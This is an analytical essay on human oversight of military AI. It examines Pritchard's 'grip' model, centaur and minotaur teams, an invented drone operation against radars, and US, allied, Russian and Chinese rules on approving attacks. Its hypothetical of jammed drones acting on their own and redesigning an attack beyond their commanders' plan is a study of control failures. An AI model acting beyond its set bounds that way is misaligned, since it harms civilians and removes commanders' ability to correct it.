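With adjustable autonomy, the machine can start the handover. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002) describes machines that change their own level of autonomy to suit the situation and may pass a decision to a user or another machine. One rule is to pass it on whenever the expected utility of doing so (the average benefit, weighted by the probability of each outcome) is higher than that of deciding alone. If an AI had an hour to decide whether a vehicle was a missile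 launcher and was unsure, it might ask an officer, but not if the launcher was about to fire. A rigid version of these handovers "failed dramatically" when the researchers tried it with teams of people and machines.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a military model in which the AI's authority, *U*, rises and falls continuously. Its rate of change is

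*dU/dt* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

where *T* is the person's trust in the AI, *S* is how far the two share a picture of the situation, *σ* is the uncertainty of the surroundings, and each *k* is a weight. They simulated an hour of planning for an imaginary cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences, starting with *T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.35, and with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The AI's authority therefore begins by growing at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18.

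Maathuis and Cools wanted the AI's authority to fall whenever uncertainty spiked. But with these starting values, it would grow slightly (at 0.0175) even if uncertainty jumped to 1, and would fall only if trust or shared awareness had also dropped. In the simulation, trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's authority. The balance between military advantage and harm to civilians was favourable for only 44 per cent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools chose all the numbers, so the simulation illustrates a danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

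Adjustable autonomy doesn't involve exchanging roles either. When the AI in the simulation gains or loses authority, its autonomy changes in Pritchard's terms, but its role-exchange doesn't, because its job is still to help judge whether the attack would be proportionate.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre calls a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the mythical creature with a human head and torso and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many military teams to instead resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. In these teams, an AI gives directions and people do the physical work.

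They argue that thinking has turned out to be easier to automate than moving about. Software can combine data from drones and satellites to pick out targets, but robots struggle with mud, rubble and the loading of shells. Machines will therefore replace people in many executive jobs before they replace them in manual ones. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and where to find it, and it stores the goods in an order that is efficient but so jumbled that workers couldn't find anything without it. In an artillery unit run this way, soldiers would tow the guns into place and load them, while software chose the targets and perhaps aimed and fired. This would reverse the earlier roles, in which people made the decisions and machines supplied the physical power.

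The argument depends on robots continuing to lag behind. If they caught up, an army might have less use for people's physical abilities as well as their thinking. Sparrow and Henschke see a danger that the software needed for better robots would also make AI better at strategy. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that the exchange will extend to commanders, who will become the agents of advanced AI systems and carry out strategies they can't understand.

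A team can also become a minotaur without anyone planning it. If a headset marks someone as a threat, a soldier is unlikely to contradict it, especially when the software uses sensor data the soldier can't see. Soldiers may gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that teams operating the Phalanx and C-RAM guns are already minotaurs, because a human in the loop who is unlikely to overrule the machine isn't really in charge.

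The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but if a human captain commands the AI, the company as a whole may be a centaur.

Minotaurs don't always have high role-exchange. The artillery software chooses targets within a plan that people wrote, so it has only tactical control on Pritchard's scale, even though it directs soldiers. An AI that redesigned a whole campaign for three hundred drones would be near the top of his scale without commanding any soldiers.

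## What do the two dimensions show when they are combined?

Pritchard plots autonomy against role-exchange on a square and calls an AI system's position in it "grip". He defines grip as the relationship between a human decision-maker, normally a commander, and an autonomous system. He wanted a word with a physical feel. People hold a weapon, a lever and a steering wheel differently, and can hold any of them wrongly. Grip is specific to a time, place and unit, so a commander may have a tight grip on one system and a loose grip on another at the same moment.

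### Four forms of grip

Pritchard divides a line for autonomy in half, with a human in the loop on one side and a human on the loop on the other. The line runs from simple automation at the low end to a machine that no one can stop at the high end. He divides a second line, for role-exchange, between directing forces within a human plan and redesigning the operation itself. Crossing the two lines produces a square with four quarters, and the AI has the most authority in the top right. The names of the quarters suggest that human control gradually loosens.

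| Form | What the AI does | Communications | Tempo | Characteristic risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (low autonomy, low role-exchange) | Finds patterns and recommends how to use forces and supplies | Dependable links between the AI and the people who decide | The speed of human thought | Falling behind an enemy whose AI has more authority | Little or no jamming, and an enemy without AI |
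| Semi-closed (low autonomy, high role-exchange) | Leads the design of the operation, while people decide | The same links | Faster, until the commander can no longer absorb the proposals | Plans that no one can explain | Planning and exercises, when speed is not decisive |
| Semi-open (high autonomy, low role-exchange) | Carries out a human plan by itself | Fewer links, but rules of engagement that limit effects in time and space | High, within the plan | Escalation, and cut-off units that follow different plans | Likely to be the most common form as autonomous weapons spread |
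| Fully open (high autonomy, high role-exchange) | Designs the operation and carries it out | No stated requirement, but initial limits in time and space | The highest possible | Unpredictable behaviour that leaves the commander behind | An enemy with comparable AI |

Pritchard also offers a version without quarters, in which grip can be any point in the square. A staff can then draw an arrow from its current grip to the one it wants.

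He likens the fully closed form to the "expert systems" (programs that gave specialist advice) that a US Army journal discussed in 1986. Such a program might notice that two brigades need the same road on the same morning. He thinks misidentified targets and deceived sensors pose only a small danger here, because people keep the authority to act. He thinks this form would solve the scheduling problems of a complicated operation against an enemy without AI, "but no more".

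With a semi-closed grip, the commander may see plans that a staff would never have dared to propose. Pritchard's examples are splitting up a Marine task force, which normally fights as a single unit, and holding artillery in reserve. But the AI may not be able to explain why a plan should work, and the commander needs enough time to understand it. A general who signs forty AI-designed orders an hour is approving them without proper review, and has unintentionally moved close to a fully open grip.

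An AI under a semi-open grip follows a human plan, which limits its options even when it behaves strangely. But it may pursue its objectives in ways that make it hard for the staff to measure progress, and it may do so much damage so quickly that the enemy escalates. A fully open grip removes the limit set by the plan. Pritchard expects commanders to be drawn towards it when one AI fights another, because each side's decision cycle could then last microseconds. People would have to catch up with the battle afterwards and decide, with advice from the staff and the AI itself, whether to widen or narrow the AI's boundaries.

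The four forms make sense only if "in the loop" has its ordinary meaning. Under Pritchard's wording, the gun that shot down nine rockets in a night would have low autonomy because officers had set its rules. It also did no planning, so it would count as fully closed. But he describes the fully closed form as software that gives advice, and the gun fired without requesting approval. Under the ordinary definition, the gun is semi-open, which is clearly the correct classification.

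### Who authorises lethal force?

No form of grip amounts to advance approval for a machine to kill. Pritchard expects a senior commander or national authorities to make that decision, and they may also authorise lethal force for specific places, times and conditions.

This separates the decision to give an AI control from the decision to let it use force, which are easy to confuse. A commander could place fuel deliveries under a fully open grip, and the AI could reroute every tanker in the theatre without having permission to shoot at anything. But this also means the name of a form doesn't establish whether the machines may kill. Two drone squadrons could both be semi-open, even if one is armed and authorised to attack and the other only takes photographs.

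The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the speeds Pritchard has in mind. An AI that decides in microseconds can't wait for a general to approve each shot. To use lethal force at all, it needs the general's permission beforehand for a whole class of attacks. Someone senior has then approved the use of force, but no human is in the loop for any single attack.

### How a commander changes grip

Planners already divide operations into phases, but Pritchard argues that giving each phase its own form of grip is not enough. A grip may need to change in the middle of a phase, even if the mission, the organisation of the forces and the rules of engagement stay the same. For example, jamming may cut off part of a force, the enemy may destroy a headquarters or start to gain the initiative, or an attack may lose tempo. Troops at the front may also need a different grip from those dealing with enemy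 units left behind it.

He considers whether tempo or risk, which officers already use in planning, could serve the same purpose. Tempo compares one side's speed with the other's, so it helps little with a semi-closed grip, where the AI and the staff aren't competing with anyone on speed. He thinks risk, which applies to everything in war, is too broad to show how people and machines should fit together in time and space.

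The commander decides whether to change grip, but the Department of Defense and the staff do most of the preparation. The Department writes the policy, develops the technology and pays for shared systems such as cyber security. The staff arranges for people and AI to train together and looks after the data the AI depends on. It compares the hazards of the operation with what the AI can do, works out the tempo the operation needs, and positions forces so that a change is possible. It also tells the commander when a change might be coming and what authority it would require. The commander tells the staff what conditions would justify a change and, when they arise, weighs trust against risk before deciding.

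Pritchard presents this as an extension of mission command. The Army doctrine he used had six elements: mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders, initiative and acceptance of risk. He observes that a description such as "lacks trust, unable to assume risk" could fit an immature AI as well as a badly led headquarters. Armies have centuries of experience in correcting these faults in people, but with a machine, staffs and engineers have to work on the same six elements by technical means, for example by building software that can explain its reasoning and so add to shared understanding.

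The extension depends on a particular reading of mission command. Pritchard uses the definition of Daniel Cox, who also directed the monograph: the ability to centralise and decentralise an organisation to exploit opportunities. According to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the Army defines mission command as an approach that empowers subordinates to make decisions. Under Cox's definition, centralising is as much a part of mission command as decentralising. But a commander who takes decisions back from subordinates is moving away from mission command as the Army defines it, so Pritchard's process would need another name.

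The Army's definition now includes competence, which was not one of Pritchard's six elements. He mentions that commanders judge competence when they decide how much to delegate, but it probably deserves more prominence when the subordinate is a machine, because a commander needs to know above all whether the machine can do the job.

Pritchard also gives no rule for weighing trust against risk. He calls the calculation subjective and says that a change in one element may not produce a proportional change in the decision. Two generals with the same facts could therefore choose opposite forms and both be following his model.

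### An invented operation

Suppose an army has landed at the port and now has to capture an airfield 80 kilometres inland. Twelve radars guide the missiles that protect the airfield.

The general has two weeks to plan, so speed is not decisive and a semi-closed grip fits. The AI designs the operation and proposes holding half of the rocket artillery in reserve on the first day. No one on the staff would have suggested this, and the AI's explanation doesn't convince them. They spend three days war-gaming the plan against officers playing the enemy. The general keeps the reserve but removes a helicopter landing that went badly in every game, and no forces move until the general signs the orders.

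For the attack on the radars, the general wants a higher tempo and switches to a semi-open grip. Pritchard notes that letting machines select material targets (equipment, as opposed to people) may speed up attacks on air defences relative to the enemy's ability to repair them. Suppose the enemy has twelve radars and needs four hours to repair a damaged one. If an officer has to approve each strike, the drones can hit two radars an hour. After four hours eight radars are out of action, but from then on the enemy repairs them as fast as the drones hit them, so four are always working. If the drones choose among the radars themselves and hit six an hour, all twelve are down after two hours, and the first won't return for another two, which gives aircraft a gap in which to reach the airfield.

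The general's superiors must still authorise the use of force. For six hours, they allow the drones to destroy any radar transmitting inside a marked area. These are material targets, but the radar crews may well be killed too, and no one will approve the individual strikes.

An hour into the attack, jamming cuts off the drones in the south. Until then an officer could have recalled them, so a human was on the loop. Now the human is out of the loop, although the plan, the drones and the permission have not changed. The point for the southern drones moves towards the end of the autonomy line on the version of the square without quarters, but the drones stay semi-open on the version with quarters.

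Pritchard treats lost communications as a possible occasion to change grip, but the general can't tighten the grip on the southern drones then, because the order would never reach them. Their instructions for losing contact have to be set before take-off. The two standard options are "fail-safe", where the weapon shuts down or enters a safe mode, and "fail-deadly", where it fights on until the enemy destroys it. Pritchard would reserve that choice for a combatant command, such as the headquarters for all US forces in the Pacific, or for someone higher, so the most important decision about the southern drones is probably not the general's.

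Meanwhile, friendly troops are about to capture one of the radars intact, so the general orders a branch plan (an alternative prepared in advance) that spares it. The northern drones receive the order, but a southern drone is already on its way to that radar. Pritchard anticipates that an AI that loses contact will gradually come to operate in a different context from the rest of the force, and that forces in different parts of the battlefield may end up following different plans.

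The general could have allowed the drones' software to redesign the attack if it lost contact, which would have been a fully open grip. If the enemy had then switched off the radars, the software might have redirected the drones to destroy the bridge that the radar crews needed to escape. Whether it could do so would have depended on the boundaries set at the start and on whether anyone had considered the bridge when setting them.

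Two days later the army holds the airfield. Behind the front, troops search inhabited villages for enemy units that the advance bypassed. Pritchard expects this kind of work to need more human oversight and to tolerate slower responses, so the general chooses a fully closed grip. Software compares drone pictures and marks possible hiding places, and people decide what to do about each one. Driverless lorries carry fuel through the same villages on routes that the staff chose, which is a semi-open grip. Both grips are used in the same place at the same time, so a single label for the phase would be wrong about one of them.

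### What the square leaves out

The square would have prompted the general to ask how much the AI should design and how much it should do alone. But the square doesn't cover which targets the drones could attack, how long their permission lasted, or whether anyone could undo the damage.

A drone that hunts transmitting radars and a drone that hunts men with rifles sit at the same point in the square, because each follows a human plan and attacks without approval. But the second drone has a far harder job, because it has to distinguish fighters from farmers guarding their sheep. Permission for six hours and permission for six weeks also look the same, although in six weeks the situation can change in ways the people who gave permission never imagined. Jamming a radar and blowing it up look the same too, although an operator can turn off a jammer aimed at the wrong transmitter but can't undo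 an explosion.

Pritchard acknowledges that material targets and limits on lethal force by place and time matter, but he treats them as conditions around the model rather than as part of it. A commander might reasonably defend the square as an aid to discussion, since rules of engagement already cover these conditions and no staff would bother to draw a diagram with five dimensions. That defence fails if people use the square to judge danger, which Pritchard encourages by saying that a fully open grip carries the highest risk. For example, a fully open grip on fuel deliveries is probably less dangerous than a fully closed program that recommends houses to bomb.

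The square also treats very different machines as one kind. Pritchard defines AI for his purposes as narrow AI, built for specific tasks, that is becoming more general, and he counts autonomous weapons as an aspect of it. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) objects to this habit in military debate. It urges researchers, developers and policymakers to specify which systems they mean and the benefits and risks of those systems. A staff could follow this advice by labelling each point in the square with the system, its permitted targets, how long its permission lasts and whether its effects are reversible. The labels would make the diagram less elegant, but officers using it would be more likely to understand it in the same way.

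### How much weight the monograph can bear

Several majors at the School of Advanced Military Studies wrote monographs on AI around this time as part of a year-long course. Oliva (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Operational Art*, studied IBM's question-answering program Watson and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and treated AI as a way to sharpen the thinking of commanders and their staffs. Branch (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational-Level Planning*, studied AI's use in planning, and Harrison (2019), in *Better Together*, considered how AI could join in a team's thinking. Cox directed the monographs by Oliva, Branch and Pritchard. Oliva's proposals mostly fall in the fully closed quarter, while Pritchard was distinctive in asking what lies in the other three.

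The school approved his monograph in May 2019, with the standard notice that the opinions are his own and not necessarily those of the Army's college or any other government agency, so it is one officer's proposal that no commander has to follow.

Pritchard built the model mainly from policy papers and technology roadmaps, because there was no history of AI warfare. He reports no experiment, wargame or survey of commanders. His descriptions of the four forms, including which is fastest and which will become most common, are therefore predictions. Some would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask twenty staffs to plan the airfield operation, teach half of them about grip, and count how many in each group decide in advance what the drones should do when they lose contact. If the count were the same in both groups, the new vocabulary would have added little.

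He also sets aside the ethical, legal and moral questions and assumes that military AI remains politically acceptable. This limits the monograph's length but makes all four forms look equally available to a commander. In practice, a lawyer might rule out one of them for a particular target before anyone compared their tempos.

Pritchard makes a more awkward assumption that engineers will have dealt with cyber security, conformance and trust before the Department of Defense adopts AI widely. The footnote to that sentence describes recent cyber-security tests as "disasters" because defence systems couldn't withstand even rudimentary attacks. This affects the comparison between the forms, because an enemy who breaks into a fully closed system can feed bad advice to a staff, which may notice, while one who breaks into a fully open system could redirect the campaign. The assumption therefore leaves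 out one of the better reasons for keeping tight control over the AI.

Trust causes a different difficulty, because his version of mission command makes weighing trust against risk the commander's main task, but a commander has little reason to weigh trust that is already in place. He perhaps means that AI will have earned a basic level of trust and that commands will judge the rest case by case. Even that basic level is still debated. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces have focused too much on whether a model is reliable and should look at how well people and machines think together under uncertainty. On this view, trust depends on the particular team and situation, so engineers can't supply it in advance.

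Pritchard sets one further limit himself. If a human-level AI emerged, he writes, his findings and recommendations would no longer be valid.

### What became of grip

Pritchard wanted the Army to add grip to the elements of operational art, the short list of concepts that planners use to picture a campaign. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2019), which appeared ten weeks after the school approved his monograph, lists ten elements, including tempo, risk and phasing, but not grip. Armies don't rewrite their doctrine in ten weeks, so the omission is not much evidence against his idea.

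In August 2019 the Army also revised the mission command doctrine that Pritchard had proposed to extend. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that "mission command" had come to mean a philosophy, a function and a set of computer systems, and that the new manual narrowed the term and brought back "command and control" alongside it. Anyone adopting Pritchard's extension today would first have to fit it to the new manual. His model was meant to serve multidomain operations, the plan for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and the Army did make that plan its operational concept in 2022, as Stenson (2022) reported in *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine*.

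There is little sign that later writers have built on grip, although some have arrived at similar ideas. The closest is *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, in The Defence Horizon Journal, which proposes a model with three axes: how centralised command is, the level of command from tactical to strategic, and the type of AI, from large models in a central computing cloud to small programs inside a vehicle or sensor. As in Pritchard's square, a commander moves between positions as an operation unfolds. A headquarters might keep tight control at the start, give units more freedom as the fighting becomes confused, and take control back briefly to coordinate a decisive attack. A special-forces raid deep in enemy territory would be highly decentralised and tactical, and would rely on AI that the troops carry.

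None of the article's 73 notes cites Pritchard, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence. The model improves on his by distinguishing types of AI, but it has no axis for how much a machine may do without human approval. Decentralisation here mainly concerns how much freedom junior human leaders have. Two lieutenants with complete freedom would be in much the same place on the model, even if one had an advisory program and the other had a gun that fires by itself. This model too omits target type, duration and reversibility.

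Other recent work stays near the closed end of Pritchard's square. Air University's *Mission Command*, a research list from the US Air Force's centre for professional education, summarises a paper arguing that AI should augment human judgement without replacing it, and that commanders should keep strict oversight so that subordinates don't rely blindly on machines. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe persistent unease among practitioners, whose plans still fall short on integration and a shared sense of direction despite better tools and far more data. Pritchard was worried about this operational-level gap in 2019.

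He thought the Army should work out its concepts before AI became widespread, but with drones it began using the systems first. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide*, Richard Creed, who directs the office that writes combined-arms doctrine, says that most of a year's effort went into fielding the systems and learning to use them. He adds that as units gain expertise, the Army can better determine what the doctrine should contain.

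## Do national doctrines require a human to approve each attack?

A country can set rules on who approves attacks in policy as well as in doctrine. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a policy directive, DoDD 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although Pritchard cites Pentagon policy as the reason lethal force remains a human decision in the United States.

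### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". *The NDAA*, by the legal analysts Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as calling for "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" someone will use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. In Sayler's example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which can then operate by itself.

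The use of drones to hunt radars around the airfield could meet this standard. Someone chose the area, knew what signals the enemy's radars gave off, set a six-hour limit and decided to launch. An officer who sent the same drones over a city without finding out whether its civilian airport used similar radars would probably have exercised too little judgement. Nobody approved the individual strikes in either case, so the difference is how carefully people decided before the launch.

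There is a reasonable case for leaving the word "appropriate" vague. A crew facing a missile that will arrive in ten seconds can't deliberate as long as an officer choosing a building to bomb, so one rule wouldn't suit both. But the directive therefore sets no minimum, and a commander who wants to do less checking can argue that less is appropriate.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before forces use it in operations, the Vice Chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

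These officials approve a type of weapon and the way forces mean to use it, but the three have no part in any particular attack. One standard they apply requires the weapon to break off, or get an operator's input before continuing, if it can't complete an engagement within the time its commander intended. This requirement would make little sense if the weapon needed an operator's input for every attack.

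Many weapons don't need the senior review. The 2012 text exempted semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets. It also exempted human-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. A third exemption covered autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, for example by jamming it. The 2023 revision added supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. So the gun that shot down nine rockets in a night would not need review if its crew could stop it. The radar-hunting drones would need it because they seek out targets and destroy them.

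This review can also be waived for urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it. Congress has left this power in place but has passed a series of laws to find out when the Pentagon uses it. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year's act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. These requirements may make officials more careful, but Congress learns of a waiver only after it has taken effect, when the weapon may already have been in use for weeks.

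### Had the directive changed by December 2026?

The 2023 text seems to have still been in force. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues treated it as current, and Tan argued that its definitions needed an update. Neither of the Pentagon's main drone announcements that autumn, a memo on counter-drone weapons and a plan for a new headquarters, is known to have replaced it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to reform lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding the weapons. The Pentagon may have amended the 2023 text without announcing it, since the law obliges it to brief congressional committees about changes but not to tell the public.

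The directive's wording changed less than the pressure to adopt AI quickly. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment". On 5 June a presidential order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement so that they could bring in the most advanced AI models quickly and from several vendors.

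This instruction concerns how fast the Pentagon buys AI and doesn't change who approves an attack, but it may still affect human judgement considerably. A model that sorts intelligence or recommends targets does not select and engage targets by itself, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive and doesn't go through the senior review. Officers could therefore come to depend on such models for most of what they know about a target without any change in the rules on autonomous weapons.

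Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported on 30 September that the new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, would be the military's twelfth combatant command, at the same level as the headquarters for the Pacific. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for establishing it by 2 December. A Senate committee had already recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems that would develop doctrine, among other tasks. If such a command does write doctrine, commanders may get guidance on when to let machines choose targets, which the directive leaves to their judgement.

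### The Senate committee's rules

The same committee, the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to put much of the directive into law. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the result as a regulatory framework that also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

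Both halves of that description come from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted as the basis of its text. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that the committee also adopted much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. The committee's draft would require designers and commanders to make it possible for people to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" as well as appropriate judgement.

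The committee tried to make these phrases more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to send them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These requirements describe a human on the loop fairly fully, and an operator who can watch and stop a weapon meets them without approving any attack.

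The rule on termination might be stricter than the directive in one respect. When jamming cut off the southern drones at the airfield, no one could call them back. Much would depend on whether the Pentagon's lawyers accepted a timer that ends the mission after six hours as a means of termination, or read the rule as requiring a link that survives jamming. The second reading would exclude many weapons that armies already use.

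Records would help mainly after an attack. If software mistook a fuel lorry for a missile launcher, investigators could see which pictures it used and how it scored them. Recording the "logic" is easy for a naval gun that compares speed and angle with set limits, but harder for a neural network, which can produce a score without an explanation that a person could check. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses matters because they leave no wreckage to investigate, as when a gun locks on to a friendly helicopter and then loses it.

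The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to establish through testing that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and a legal duty to test would achieve little without the staff to carry it out.

The draft is strictest about nuclear weapons. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, with no exception for urgency. But it would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on software for the list of targets.

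For other weapons, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If "judgment" keeps the meaning Sayler gives it, a careful decision to launch would meet this requirement, and a human would not have to approve each attack.

A separate House bill, introduced in July by Don Beyer and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, uses the phrase "human in the loop" but doesn't strictly require one. Any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), so oversight alone would be enough. A less prominent but more demanding provision would require commanders, for five years, to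 verify every AI-generated target with a source that isn't AI. If an AI system marked a lorry as a target, for instance, an officer might need a scout's report before attacking it. Missile defence would be exempt.

None of this had become law by 8 December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text, and a new draft is dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). On the same day, Zengerle (2026, *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*) reported that negotiators had removed provisions to tie the American and Israeli militaries more closely together. A committee's approval in June is therefore weak evidence of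 what the final act will contain. The rules would bind the Pentagon only after both chambers had passed them and the president had signed them.

### Britain, NATO, Russia and Israel

British policy states openly that human control of a weapon does not always require real-time supervision, which the American directive permits but does not spell out. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but says this could mean either real-time supervision or limits that people set on a system beforehand. The ministry does not always want supervision because a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than anyone could react.

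Pritchard would say that a human who sets limits beforehand is in the loop. The British paper accepts the practice but does not describe it that way, which seems more honest.

A 2017 British doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. Under this definition, the government could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any. That assurance would not have covered Israel's Harpy, which cannot understand intent. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for being out of step with those of other governments.

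NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, let each member decide whether a person must approve every attack. Members are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", ensure clear human responsibility, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The quoted phrase resembles the wording of the American directive but omits the word "human" before "judgment". The principles cover all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Thirty or so governments could probably agree on them because each could interpret them in its own way.

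Russia has argued in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that each state should choose its own forms of human control. This position accepts the principle of human control but lets the governments it is supposed to restrain decide what it requires. Pritchard discusses Russia only in a footnote. He thought Russia lacked the high-technology industry to keep up with the United States and China but was experimenting with cheap platforms, and he guessed that it would use AI to add to its firepower.

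Israel has stressed human judgement in the same talks and opposed a new treaty. A general commitment to human judgement does not settle whether a human must approve each attack, since it is compatible with both Iron Dome, which waited for an operator's command, and the Harpy, which does not.

### China's writings and official statements

Chinese military writers describe modern war as a contest between "operational systems", meaning the sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons that work together on each side. Pritchard draws this account from Jeffrey Engstrom, a RAND Corporation analyst who studied Chinese military publications. The way to win is "systems destruction warfare", which means breaking the connections in the enemy's system. This may be easier than destroying enemy forces one by one. Pritchard lists four aims: to degrade the flow of information, to degrade or disrupt essential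 functions, to disrupt the system's structure, and to upset the tempo and sequence of its actions.

At the port, an army that thought this way might jam the link between the radar and the batteries rather than attack the missile launchers, which would still work but have nothing to aim at. Or it could strike the fuel depot the day before the landing. AI would be useful for finding such weak points because it can search large amounts of data for connections that a staff would miss.

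Chinese forces also speak of "intelligentised" warfare, which they expect to follow mechanised and "informationised" (networked) warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Some officers have gone further. *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 study of Chinese military writing, which Pritchard used, quotes an army academic, Chen Hanghui. Chen expected combat to become too fast for the human mind and thought that people would have to hand most decisions to machines. This was a forecast and did not bind Chinese commanders, just as Pritchard's monograph does not bind American ones.

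Official Chinese statements are more cautious, and also carefully worded. In 2018 China told the UN talks that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, and submitted a paper listing five features of the weapons it had in mind. They would be lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that went beyond human expectations. Almost no weapon that an army would want has all five. For example, a drone that chose and attacked its own targets would not fit the description if its operators could shut it off.

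A Chinese paper of 2022 made this more explicit by adding a category of "acceptable" weapons, which could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. Under this standard, as under the Senate committee's, a person must be able to stop the weapon but need not approve each shot. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

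Public statements may differ from secret plans, and China has reason to support a ban that would require it to give up little. US promises warrant the same caution.

### Pritchard's map of the two countries

In 2019, Pritchard placed the United States in the fully closed quarter of his square, where AI gives advice and people decide, though he thought it was hedging a little by developing more autonomous systems. He placed China in both that quarter and the semi-open one, where machines carry out human plans by themselves. He thought China had not yet decided whether to keep authority at the top or pass it down.

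For the United States, Pritchard relied on the policy papers and roadmaps he used for the rest of his model, and on remarks by officials. In 2016, the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and her deputy said that autonomous systems would help commanders but not replace them in decisions on lethal force. Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described teams in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. In a 2019 planning exercise, the Army called AI a "foundational requirement" but, in Pritchard's view, treated it as better scheduling software.

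For China, besides Engstrom and Kania, he used a *Washington Times* report that the Chinese military had announced a form of algorithmic warfare in which AI predicts battlefield conditions and arranges the forces. He also cited China's Social Credit System, which he took to be a single complex AI that makes decisions about the population. That description was common at the time but inaccurate, since the system was largely a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes. It is also weak evidence of how an army would command drones.

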